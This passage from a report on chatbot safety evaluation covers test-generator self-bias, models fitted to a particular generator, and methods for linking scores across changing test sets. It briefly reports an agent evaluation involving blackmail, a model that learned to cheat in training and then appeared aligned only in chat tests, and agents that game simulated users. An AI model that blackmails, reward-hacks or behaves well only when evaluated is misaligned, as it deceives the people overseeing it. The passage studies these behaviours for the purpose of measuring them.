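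A signature that a trained classifier can detect doesn't necessarily affect any score, however. That takes separate evidence.

### Models that do best on their own tests

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write a translation test, take all three and judge the results. Each model wrote 200 texts for each direction of translation, such as Bemba to English. The prompt asked for a range of topics, lengths and styles.

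They define a model's *self-bias* as its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the tests of the others:

$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{i,i} - \frac{1}{|M| - 1} \sum_{o \neq i} \theta_{i,o}$$

Here *M* is the set of models and θᵢ,ₒ is the average rank of model *i* on the test of model *o*. Rank 1 is best, so a negative bias means that a model does better on its own test. These are the average ranks for translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish:

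| Model tested | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model comes first on its own test. Claude comes last on both of the others, which gives it a self-bias of 1.12 − 1.67, or −0.55. (The paper's caption attributes these ranks to judging alone, but they give exactly the biases the paper reports for writing and judging combined.) The pattern doesn't hold in every language, as Gemini showed no self-bias on Kurdish.

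To find out how much of the bias came from the texts, Xu and colleagues replaced the judge with MetricX-QE, a separate program that scores translations:

| Self-bias, translation into English | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| The model writes the texts and judges | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Most of GPT-4.1's bias comes from the texts, while most of Claude's comes from the judging. In these tests each model wrote a reference translation along with each text, which may have steered it towards texts it could translate well. But the bias persisted when the models wrote only the texts.

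The likely reason is that each model repeats itself. For every text, Xu and colleagues found the five most similar texts by the same model and by each of the others, using a measure of shared character sequences that runs from 0 to 100. In Bemba, GPT-4.1's texts scored 37.8 against its other texts, 32.3 against Gemini's and 31.6 against Claude's. In both Bemba and Aymara, all three models' texts were more similar to the same model's other texts than to those of the other models, even though the compared texts were on different topics.

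In 22.3% of Gemini's texts, strings of four words recurred at least ten times. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeats the word *lurawinak* dozens of times, and Gemini translated the whole run as "various other activities". When translating such texts from Bemba into English, Gemini, which had generated them, reproduced the repetition 81% of the time, less often than GPT-4.1 (87%) or Claude (95%).

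More varied texts reduced the bias. From each model's 200 texts, Xu and colleagues chose the 50 most like the model's other texts, the 50 least like them, and 50 at random, and had MetricX-QE score the translations:

| Texts used | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most alike | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| 50 at random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| 50 least alike | −0.170 | −0.195 | +0.045 |

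Using the least similar texts instead of the most similar ones reduced the bias by about a third for Gemini and GPT-4.1 and removed it for Claude. This requires generating four texts for every one kept. It also does little to correct a biased judge, since GPT-4.1's bias hardly changed (−0.280 to −0.265) when the models also acted as judges.

These results are for languages that the models write poorly. When the models wrote the texts in English, for translation into Bemba or Aymara, no bias exceeded 0.15 and the signs were mixed. On open-ended chat prompts in English, the biases were −0.02 for Gemini, −0.21 for GPT-4.1 and 0.01 for Claude. Xu and colleagues call this near zero, which is fair for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's bias towards itself was about as large in English as in Bemba (−0.22). In an English-language safety test, the effect of testing a model on texts it wrote is probably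 small. The direction of the effect is also unclear, since a familiar style helps a model translate but doesn't necessarily make it behave better.

### How much of the bias is style

Tests with answer keys have a larger source of self-bias. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had seven models write questions and answers in English for mathematics and language understanding. It divided each model's accuracy on a test by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. Self-bias was this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on a human-written one. It averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60% on both tests, a self-bias of 0.103 equals about 6 percentage points of accuracy.

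They then measured three possible causes separately. To measure the effect of style, they had each model rephrase human-written questions and then answer them. To measure the effect of subject choice, they used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators to rephrase the model's own questions and write the answer key. To measure the effect of wrong answers in the key, they had each model write a key for human-written questions and then tested the model against it.

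| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Style of the questions | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
| Choice of subject | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three effects, which exceeds the total self-bias because the effects overlap. Wrong answers in the key matter most, because a model that writes a wrong answer into the key tends to give the same answer when tested and gets a point for it. The effect of style alone was small. A conversation test has a rubric instead of an answer key. If the model that writes the rubric is later tested with it, the rubric could overlook the same problems that the model overlooks in its own replies, though neither study tested this.

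### Evidence that targets get fitted

The models in these two studies had their advantage without training on the tests, so neither study shows that a developer can fit a model to a generator. A direct test would train a model on one generator's safety cases, then measure the same behaviour on another generator's cases, on paraphrases, or on cases written by people. Published tests that change only the generator of safety cases seem to be rare.

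The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, which discusses an evaluation where a model acting as an agent can resort to blackmail. Training on prompts very similar to the evaluation reduced the blackmail rate significantly but didn't improve results on a held-out automated alignment assessment. Anthropic warns in a more technical account that such training is risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. The held-out assessment covered other situations and behaviours, however, so the result shows that a model can be fitted to a kind of scenario, which is broader than one generator's wording.

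Other studies also changed the kind of test. Kaplan describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model became misaligned after learning to cheat in training. Further safety training on chat prompts made it look aligned in chat evaluations, but it remained misaligned in agentic tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared models trained on documents about aligned and misaligned AI. The models differed on tests that resembled the training documents, but not on chat and agent tests that were less similar to them.

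Training against a benchmark doesn't always fit a model to it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods that improved scores on several safety benchmarks at once, for ten kinds of failure. The best methods also reduced failures in multi-turn audits and on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained for. Optimising for several benchmarks together may have helped, since a trick that works on only one raises the overall score less. Anthropic also found that training on documents about its constitution for Claude, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved alignment on tests that looked nothing like them.

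Comparisons are cleaner for simulated users, because researchers can change only the model that plays the user. These studies mostly measure helpfulness or task success, not safety. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes "user-simulator hacking", in which an agent learns phrasings that draw extra hints out of one predictable simulator. An agent trained with a simulator at a temperature of 0.1 earned higher training rewards than one trained at 1.0, but did worse when other models played the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports the same pattern for assistants trained with a model that was simply told to act as a user. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned its role from data did well with a wider range of users.

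A smaller experiment gave a less clear result. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained the same model twice on customer-service tasks, once with a 20-billion-parameter model playing the user and once with a 120-billion-parameter one. After four passes through the training tasks, each version outscored the other when tested with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, this pattern had disappeared. With 34 test tasks and one training run per version, the early pattern could easily have been chance.

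Prompt filters provide the most evidence. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets. The chance that a classifier scored a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one was 99.6% on new prompts from familiar datasets, but fell to 91.2% when he held a whole dataset out of training. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features he examined were shortcuts that depended on particular datasets being present.

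Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well by recognising the source. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because there was still a gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds. Four standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, failed to close the gap. The datasets differ in subject and type of attack as well as authorship, so the figures don't isolate the effect of changing the generator.

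*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a still larger drop. The filter Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The public prompts may have leaked into the filter's training data, and the new ones used professional framing to hide their intent, which makes them harder regardless of what the filter was trained on.

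Training on generated data can also improve a model's performance on real cases. In *ATBench* (2026), a small model trained on 2,000 generated records of agents at work became better at judging the safety of real records. A filter that has learned some of a generator's patterns may therefore still have learned a good deal about harm.

### A test with an unseen generator

A team can check its own chatbot by comparing how much it improved on the stored cases with how much it improved on cases from a generator that played no part in development. Write *f* for a failure rate, A for the stored set and B for the unseen generator's cases:

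$$\text{excess gain} = (f_{\text{old},A} - f_{\text{new},A}) - (f_{\text{old},B} - f_{\text{new},B})$$

Adding the fresh batch from the earlier contamination check separates familiarity with particular cases from familiarity with the style. With invented results:

| | Stored set | New batch, same generator | Unseen generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% | 21% | 25% |
| New version | 10% | 12% | 22% |
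| Gain | 10 points | 9 points | 3 points |

The excess gain is 7 points. One point disappears with a fresh batch, which might be due to leakage or selection. The other 6 disappear only with a change of generator. The "gift" rule from the beginning would produce this result if 60% of the first generator's cases and 20% of the second's mentioned a gift.

The old version has to take both tests because its failure rate was already 5 points higher on the unseen generator's cases, and that difference is not evidence of fitting.

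With 200 cases in each set, the standard error is again about 3.1 points, so the 7-point excess is 2.3 standard errors and the 6-point part is only 1.9. The team would need about 420 cases in each set for an 80% chance of detecting a real 6-point difference.

Even a clear excess gain on the stored set can arise without any fitting to its generator's phrasings, if the stored cases were harder for the old version. Suppose an update halves the failure rate everywhere, from 20% to 10% on the stored set and from 8% to 4% on the unseen generator's cases. The excess gain is then 6 points. The team should therefore also compare the gains as proportions of the old failure rates, and prefer a second generator whose cases are about as hard for the old version as the stored ones. In the table above, the new version removed half of the old failures on the stored set but only 12% on the unseen generator's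 cases, which is harder to explain by a difference in difficulty.

The cases also need to match in content. If the second generator writes from the same list of scenarios and the same judge scores both sets, an excess gain points to wording and framing. If the second generator invents its own scenarios from the same description of the behaviour, the choice of situations can also contribute to the excess. Using new scenarios is closer to what the team wants to know about real users, but using the same list is better for finding the cause.

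It is better to test with two or three unseen generators than with one, which may have peculiarities. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested its agents with nine simulated users, none of them used in training, and its method improved the average score with all nine. Such a consistent gain is hard to attribute to the peculiarities of any one simulator.

### Comparing the remedies

Yuan and colleagues tested several remedies for self-bias in the same setting. These are their results for mathematics, with each test's correlation with a human-written test in the last column:

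| How the models build the test | Self-bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| One generator, topics pooled from several models | 0.118 | 0.789 |
| One generator, questions rephrased by randomly chosen models | 0.107 | 0.795 |
| One generator, answers checked against other models' | 0.111 | 0.830 |
| All three of these changes | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| All three, with questions from several generators | 0.022 | 0.922 |
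| The same, with more weight on the less biased generators | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Mixing generators produced most of the reduction. Much of this is dilution, because with three generators only a third of the questions each model faces are its own. Dilution alone would reduce 0.100 to 0.033, and Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 with three generators mixed equally and 0.008 with seven. The whole procedure used about 30% more tokens.

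Using several generators also limits fitting. If the team in the first example had used four generators and only one wrote about gifts, the habit would appear in 15% of the cases, and the new line in the system prompt would gain 2.25 points instead of 9. Four such lines, one for each generator's habit, would still gain 9 points in total, so using several generators makes fitting slower and easier to notice but doesn't rule it out. The generators should also come from different companies. Sun and colleagues' classifier was less accurate at telling apart four sizes of one model family (59.8%, where guessing would score 25%), which suggests that their styles overlap.

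Paraphrasing takes less work but is less effective. Rephrasing by other models cut self-bias by about a tenth in mathematics and not at all in a test of common sense (0.110 to 0.111). It changes the wording but keeps the situation, the user's motives and the order of events that the first generator invented. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) found that repeated paraphrasing made human and model-written research ideas harder to tell apart, so several rounds may work better than one, but each round also risks changing what the case tests. Using several paraphrases of each question, like Kaplan's six versions, guards against a result that depends on one particular sentence but adds little independent evidence.

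Taking the content from outside the generator helps with the choice of situations. Deniz and colleagues base their safety prompts on a database of documented AI incidents rather than on harms invented by a model, but a language model still writes the prompts.

Habits that all generators share are harder to deal with. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the report on a safety filter, describes generated prompts as too clean, uniformly grammatical and overly explicit, and warns that a filter trained on them learns those traits instead of the safety policy. The filter's developers give the generator a real prompt to imitate in length, tone and vocabulary. They also have it write each harmful prompt together with a harmless one in the same style, so that style can't reveal which is harmful. A conversation test could do the same by pairing the woman who believes her dog is telepathic with one who is writing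 a story about a telepathic dog.

Cases written by people are the most direct check on shared habits, but they are expensive and have recognizable patterns too. Fomin's datasets include human writing, and a classifier could identify the source of a prompt 96.6% of the time. A small human-written set also gives an imprecise estimate. With 50 such cases and 200 stored ones, the excess gain has a standard error of about 5 points, so only an excess of roughly 10 points would be distinguishable from noise.

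Holding a generator out of development takes little work beyond running it, and it's the only one of these remedies that measures fitting instead of trying to prevent it. The same idea works for judges. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained models on the verdicts of either GPT-5 mini or Qwen 3 32B and used the other to score the results. Once the team starts rewriting the system prompt to fix failures on the held-out generator's test cases, that generator has become part of development, and the next check needs a new one.

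## How can new cases be added without breaking the series?

A team that changes its test cases can still compare scores across the change if it runs the old version of its chatbot on the new cases or keeps some of the old cases in the new set. If it does neither, the old and new scores belong to separate series, and the difference between them means very little.

### Running the old version on the new cases

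In the earlier two-by-two example, version 1 fails 20% of batch A and version 2 fails 26% of batch B. In an *overlap run*, the team also tests version 1 on batch B. It fails 27%, so version 2 is 1 point better on the new cases. To continue the old chart, the team adds that change to version 1's old score:

$$20\% + (26\% - 27\%) = 19\%$$

The overlap requires 200 extra runs. The 1-point change comes from a paired comparison, with a standard error of about 2.4 points if the paired scores have a correlation of 0.7. The overlap also suggests that batch B is 7 points harder for version 1, but that estimate compares different cases and has a standard error of 4.2 points. The team doesn't need that estimate to continue the chart.

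Testing only version 1 on both batches can't reveal an interaction. The 19% is right only if version 2 would also beat version 1 by 1 point on batch A. The team can check this by running version 2 on batch A, which takes another 200 runs. With batches of this size the check has an error of about 3 points, so it would miss a modest interaction.

If the company that hosts version 1 has withdrawn it, nobody can run it on batch B. If the team stored the cases in batch A, it can still run version 2 on them to measure the effect of changing the model. But teams often replace a set because it has leaked or because every version passes it, which makes the old cases poorly suited to comparing versions. It is safer to run the outgoing version on the new cases while it is still available.

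An overlap run is also useful after a correction. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), an update of a test for workplace agents, ran GPT-4 on both the original and the corrected benchmark, and GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57%. The corrections affected at most about 14% of the tasks, so on balance more than half of those tasks must have gone from fail to pass. Anyone who compared a 2026 model's score on the corrected benchmark with GPT-4's published 49% would have credited the new model with eight points that came from the corrections.

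### METR's change of task suite

METR has made the same kind of link for many models at once. In January 2026, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to different software for running them. It then estimated the time horizons of 14 models again. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) to 320, although the model was the same. (Both figures predate the curve-fitting correction of March 2026 described earlier.)

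The last column below shows what METR would have got by re-measuring only Opus 4.5 and multiplying every other horizon by the same 1.11:

| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Old suite × 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 320 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 153 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 104 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 62 |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 9.4 |

The change in one model's score would not have reliably predicted the changes in the others. Some of the differences are noise, since the 95% interval for GPT-5 on the new suite runs from 117 to 480 minutes. But the older models' horizons generally fell and the newer ones' rose, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

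*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) took the seven models with published horizons on both suites and fitted a line to the logarithms of those horizons. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. That slope alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137, which accounts for most of the change METR found.

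METR also tried to separate the effect of the new tasks from that of the new software by running five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 minutes to 270 with the new software, so the new tasks must have more than made up for that drop. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. On the new tasks, however, each of the three models that METR ran with both versions of the software had almost the same horizon with either one. METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to random noise.

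An overlap on this scale requires many long runs. The suite has about 230 tasks and each model typically attempts each one eight times, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). That makes roughly 1,800 attempts per model and more than 25,000 for 14 models, many of them hours long.

It was also incomplete, because it left out 19 of the 33 models for which METR had published horizons on the old suite. Some were no longer available, some needed a substantially different scaffold, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. METR ran two models, including o1-preview, on the new tasks shortly before the models were withdrawn. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it kept the old estimates and drew a hybrid trend through the old and new points. The hybrid doubling time is 196 days, the same as before. If the new suite would have lowered those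 three horizons as it lowered GPT-4's, the hybrid trend understates the growth.

The enlarged suite was already nearly saturated by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The next set of longer tasks will need another overlap.

### Keeping some cases as anchors

A school testing agency can't give this year's test to last year's third-graders, so it includes some of last year's questions in the new test. *Anchor cases* are cases that appear in both an old and a new set. Using them to put two sets of scores on one scale is a form of *linking*.

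Suppose the team has two sets of 300 cases, with 100 cases in common. It tests version 1 on the old set and version 2 on the new set. These are pass rates:

| | Whole set (300) | Anchors (100) | Other cases (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, old set | 70% | 72% | 69% |
| Version 2, new set | 74% | 78% | 72% |
| Difference | 4 points | 6 points | 3 points |

The anchors are the only cases that both versions were run on, and on them the gain is 6 points rather than 4. If version 2 had gained as much on the old set's other 200 cases, it would have passed 75% of them. It passed 72% of the new cases, so these appear to be 3 points harder. On the scale of the old set, version 2's score is 76%.

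The anchors are less conclusive than the neat table suggests. At a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the 6-point gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28 + 0.78 \times 0.22 - 2 \times 0.7 \times \sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28 \times 0.78 \times 0.22}}{100}} \approx 0.034$$

or 3.4 points, so the gain is only 1.8 standard errors. The team would need about 250 anchors for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 6 points.

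Geisinger, Foley and colleagues' *Report on the 2006 and 2007 Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test* (2007) sets strict conditions for good anchors. They should represent the whole test in content and difficulty, keep exactly the same wording and appear in a similar position. For a generated set, this means choosing anchors at random from every kind of scenario. Choosing cases because the old version failed them would bring back regression to the mean. If the set contains variants of the same scenario, the team should keep or replace them together, and count scenarios rather than cases when calculating the error.

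Short anchors cause bias as well as noise. *The Impact of Anchor Test Length on Equating Results* (Ricker and von Davier, 2007) found that bias tended to grow as the anchor test became shorter. Cambridge Assessment's *The biggest equating study in the world ever* compared 69 techniques on data from 1,000 real examinations, with anchors making up 18% to 40% of each test. The anchor share in this example, one third, is within that range. But that study used groups of 50 to 2,000 candidates, while a team comparing two versions of a chatbot has only two candidates.

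### Item response theory

Adding 6 points stops making sense near the ends of the scale. If version 1 had passed 95% of the old set, version 2 would come out at 101%. *Item response theory*, which testing agencies use for linking, avoids this by modelling the chance of passing each case:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here *θ* is the ability of the test taker, *b* is the difficulty of the case, and *a* is how sharply the case separates able test takers from less able ones. A test taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing.

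Only the difference *θ* − *b* matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If the team fits the formula separately to the old and new sets, the same anchor might get a difficulty of 0.5 in the old fit and 0.2 in the new one. Adding 0.3 to every ability and difficulty in the new fit puts them on the old scale. If the units differ, the team also has to multiply by a constant.

As a rough illustration, suppose that *a* is 1 and that the cases within each group are equally hard. A rise from 72% to 78% on the anchors is then a gain of 0.32 units. The same gain raises an old score of 70% to 76%, which matches simple addition, and an old score of 95% to 96%.

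The models being tested can also provide the link. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) divided large benchmarks into subsets of items and fitted each separately. Every model had answered every item, so the models served as "common persons" linking the subsets. This is an overlap run with between 3,467 and 4,680 models per calibration, far more than the number of versions any team has of its own chatbot.

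Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied nearly the same formula to whole benchmarks:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

*C*ₘ is the capability of model *m*, *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, α_b is its slope, and σ is the S-shaped curve from the previous formula. Setting the difficulty of the benchmark WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the scale. On this scale, GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 1, GPT-4 should score 50% and GPT-5 about 74%, even if nobody has run either model on it.

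Ho and colleagues fitted values for 179 models and 38 benchmarks from 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can handle so many gaps because different benchmarks were run on some of the same models. If one group of models had taken only old benchmarks and another only new ones, the scores would provide no way to compare the two groups. The fitting program would probably still return numbers, because it includes a penalty that pulls values towards a default. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, and they name sufficient overlap as the main practical constraint.

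Their formula also assumes that a single number describes each model, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images. The assumption may be harder to defend for tests of behaviour. In the older collection that Deniz and colleagues examined, models that refused many harmful requests did badly on tests for harmful language. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) cautions that the simpler forms of item response theory need evidence that one underlying ability drives the answers.

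The choice of curve can also decide whether two tests appear to have the same scale. If they do, the slope between their scores is near 1, and a constant shift is enough to link them. For six models with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* found a slope of 0.976 after converting the scores with the S-shaped curve, 1.312 with raw percentages and 1.984 with logarithms. These six pairs of scores therefore support using a constant shift only when they are converted with the S-shaped curve.

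*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses this kind of scale to add new cases to an existing series. For each category of test, a generator writes candidate cases and a panel of reference models attempts them. The method keeps the cases that are neither too easy nor too hard for at least one panel model. These cases serve as anchors, which define the difficulty scale on which later cases are placed. The anchors are less useful for a new model that is much stronger or weaker than the panel, so the method generates more cases near that model's limit.

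*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes the same problem with a fixed calibration. Every item that no earlier model solved gets the same maximum difficulty, so the calibration can't distinguish between these items when a better model arrives. The team then has to refit the scale with new results.

### Replacing part of the set each time

Many teams simply replace some of the cases and compare the overall scores. This keeps part of the benefit of a frozen set. Suppose both sets have *n* cases and share a fraction λ of them. Write σ² for the variance of either version's results and ρ for the correlation between their results on the same case. Each average has a variance of σ²/*n*. The averages are related only through the λ*n* shared cases, so their covariance is

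$$\frac{\lambda n \times \rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\lambda\rho\sigma^2}{n}$$

Subtracting twice this from the sum of the variances gives

$$\text{Var}(D) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}(1 - \lambda\rho)$$

With λ = 1 this is the paired variance from the earlier section, and with λ = 0 it is the variance for separate cases.

The formula leaves out the batch effect, which returns through the replaced cases. If batch B is harder than batch A by some amount, replacing a share 1 − λ of the cases moves the overall score by 1 − λ times that amount. For 400 cases, σ² = 0.25 and ρ = 0.6, the standard errors in points are:

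| Share of cases kept | No batch effect | Batch effect of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Half | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| None | 3.5 | 5.5 |

More cases would reduce the middle column but not the extra error in the last one.

The simple difference isn't the best use of a half-shared set. The 200 shared cases give a paired comparison with an error of 3.2 points and no batch effect. The replaced cases give a separate, less precise comparison. The simple difference weights the two equally, whereas weighting each by its precision gives a better estimate:

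| Estimate from a half-shared set | No batch effect | Batch effect of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Simple difference | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Shared cases only | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Weighted by precision | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The best weight on the shared cases is 71% without a batch effect and 81% with one, so a team needs a rough idea of how much batches vary to choose the weight. If the team has also changed its generator, it should probably use only the shared cases. A generator whose cases are 7 points harder would shift the simple difference by 3.5 points and the weighted difference by about 1.3, but it wouldn't change the difference on the shared cases.

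### How errors build up over many changes

Each link adds its own error. Suppose the team replaces all 200 cases at every release and runs only the new version and the one before it on each new batch. With failure rates near 20%, each link has an error of 2.2 points. Comparing version 5 with version 1 requires adding up four changes, so the error is √4 × 2.2, or 4.4 points. After seven changes it is 5.8 points. If batches vary by 3 points, comparing the raw scores from the first and last batches, without any overlap runs, would have the same 5.8-point error.

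The team can avoid this by keeping one old version as a permanent reference and running it on every new batch. The comparison between the newest version and the reference then uses the same cases, so its error stays at about 2.2 points no matter how often the cases change. The error would be closer to 2.8 points if the correlation fell to 0.5 as the versions became less similar. An open model whose weights the team holds can serve as a reference that nobody can withdraw.

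If no old version will remain available, a permanent core of anchor cases does a similar job. If 100 of the 400 cases in the last example are anchors, the error is 4.5 points, no matter how many times the other 300 have changed. But models will have had longer to see the anchor cases than any others.

### When the anchors themselves change

Linking treats any change on the anchors as a change in the models. A leaked anchor violates that assumption. In the example with 100 anchors, suppose that 20 had leaked before version 2's training:

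| | 80 unleaked anchors | 20 leaked anchors | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 passes | 58 | 14 | 72 |
| Version 2 passes | 58 | 20 | 78 |

The whole gain comes from the leaked cases, and it also distorts the team's estimate of how hard the 200 new cases are. The team concluded from the false 6-point gain that the new cases were 3 points harder than the old ones, when they are 3 points easier. If the team uses the wrong figure to convert later scores, it will also overstate the scores of versions that were never exposed to the leaked cases.

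*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) proposes checking for leaked anchors by giving the same model each item in its original wording and in a paraphrase. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, while one that has memorised the item should do better on the original. Comparing old models with new ones is not enough, because the newer models are both more capable and more exposed to leaked items. The team could run version 2 on paraphrases of the anchors before using them for a link. Contamination may leave a ranking intact, as the study's title indicates, but it can still distort a series over time, which depends on score levels.

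Private anchors leak less easily. Geisinger and colleagues describe how Florida, from 2004, used anchor questions that didn't count towards pupils' scores, so it could publish the scored questions and keep the anchors private. An evaluator can do the same with a public benchmark.

Anchors can also change in difficulty without leaking. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, recounts Zwick's example of a US science question on acid rain that appeared four times between 1978 and 1988 and became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news. A test case based on a widely reported chatbot incident could likewise become easier, even if later models handle less famous situations no better.

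The US assessment removes questions whose difficulty has changed a lot relative to the others. Kolen points out that such a change can be hard to tell from a real change in ability. If version 2 really has improved on medical cases, the medical anchors will seem to have become easier relative to the others, and removing them would hide the improvement. The team should calculate the link with and without the suspicious anchors, and report both results if they differ.

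Even an unchanged question can become easier if it appears earlier in the test. In 2006, the share of Florida's third-graders who reached the proficient level in reading jumped from 67% to 75%, then fell to 69% the next year. Geisinger and colleagues found that the anchor questions appeared on average 19.4 places earlier than before in 2006, compared with 4.6 places earlier in 2007. Pupils tended to do better on earlier questions, so their better results on the anchors looked like greater ability and raised the converted scores for the whole test.

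Geisinger and colleagues considered this by far the most likely cause, though they didn't rule out some real improvement. They advised against rescoring the 2006 tests because no formula could correct for the changed positions. A chatbot case that runs in its own conversation has no position, but the same problem can arise when an agent works through a sequence of tasks or a judge scores several transcripts at once.

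### The lost data point of 1986

Even a deliberate link can fail, as happened with the 1986 fall in US reading scores described earlier. When the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) changed its procedures in the 1980s, it kept *bridge samples*, which Kolen explains were groups of students tested under conditions similar to the earlier ones. In 1986 the conditions were apparently not similar enough. According to Rothman, the expert panel found that students took the test 22 days earlier than in 1984 and had to answer more background questions. The panel also thought the 1984 scores might have been unusually high.

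Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling and scaling, but concluded that nobody could estimate the effect of the design changes from the existing data. They had the two scores on the diagonal of the two-by-two table and needed at least one more. NAEP therefore tested students again in 1988. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reports the results.

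The 1988 test suggested that the changed context of the old questions had caused the break, but it could not show what students would have scored in 1986 under the old conditions. Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reports that officials still considered the 1986 results "not fully understood" and again left them out of the trend. An overlap run after a break can identify the probable cause but may not recover the missing data point.

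Zwick and colleagues recommended using new questions for long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. An AI team can apply the same rule by running new cases alongside the old set for one release without counting them, then including them in the score from the next release, when both releases have been tested on them.

NAEP now runs one assessment that changes with the school curriculum and another that keeps its questions and procedures stable to track the long-term trend. Even the trend assessment eventually needed new questions, because many of them dated from the late 1960s. When NAEP replaced the outdated ones in 2004, it ran a bridge assessment under the old procedures alongside the modified assessment.

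### Choosing a schedule

A development team that releases often is probably best served by running a stored set at every change and a fresh set at longer intervals, which is close to what Promptfoo recommends. Suppose the team releases a version each month and runs the 200 stored cases on each, for 2,400 runs a year. Every quarter, it also generates 200 new cases and runs them on the current version, the previous one and the permanent reference, for another 2,400 runs a year. The quarterly batches show whether gains on the stored set carry over to new cases, and they provide the overlap needed when the stored set is no longer useful.

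A rolling benchmark replaces part of its questions at regular intervals. LiveBench, for example, is a public benchmark that adds new questions and retires old ones to limit contamination. Suppose a set of 400 cases replaces its oldest sixth with a new batch of the same size each month. Under the assumptions from the partial replacement example, including a batch effect of 3 points, a comparison between neighbouring months has an error of about 2.6 points, not much more than the 2.2 points for a frozen set.

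After six months, the two sets share no cases and the error rises to 3.9 points. That is still well below the 5.5 points for two sets each drawn from a single batch, because each rolling set averages over six batches. The averaging doesn't help if the new cases become steadily harder, which maintainers may want as models improve. Models tested in the same month on the same questions remain comparable, but old scores can't simply stay on the leaderboard beside new ones.

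Versioned sets stay fixed until the maintainers publish a replacement under a new name. This suits public benchmarks, where outsiders need to know which test produced a score. METR lists its time horizons for versions 1.0 and 1.1 separately and publishes the data behind them. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends that maintainers test common systems on both versions, with paired tasks where possible, and otherwise treat the versions as separate.

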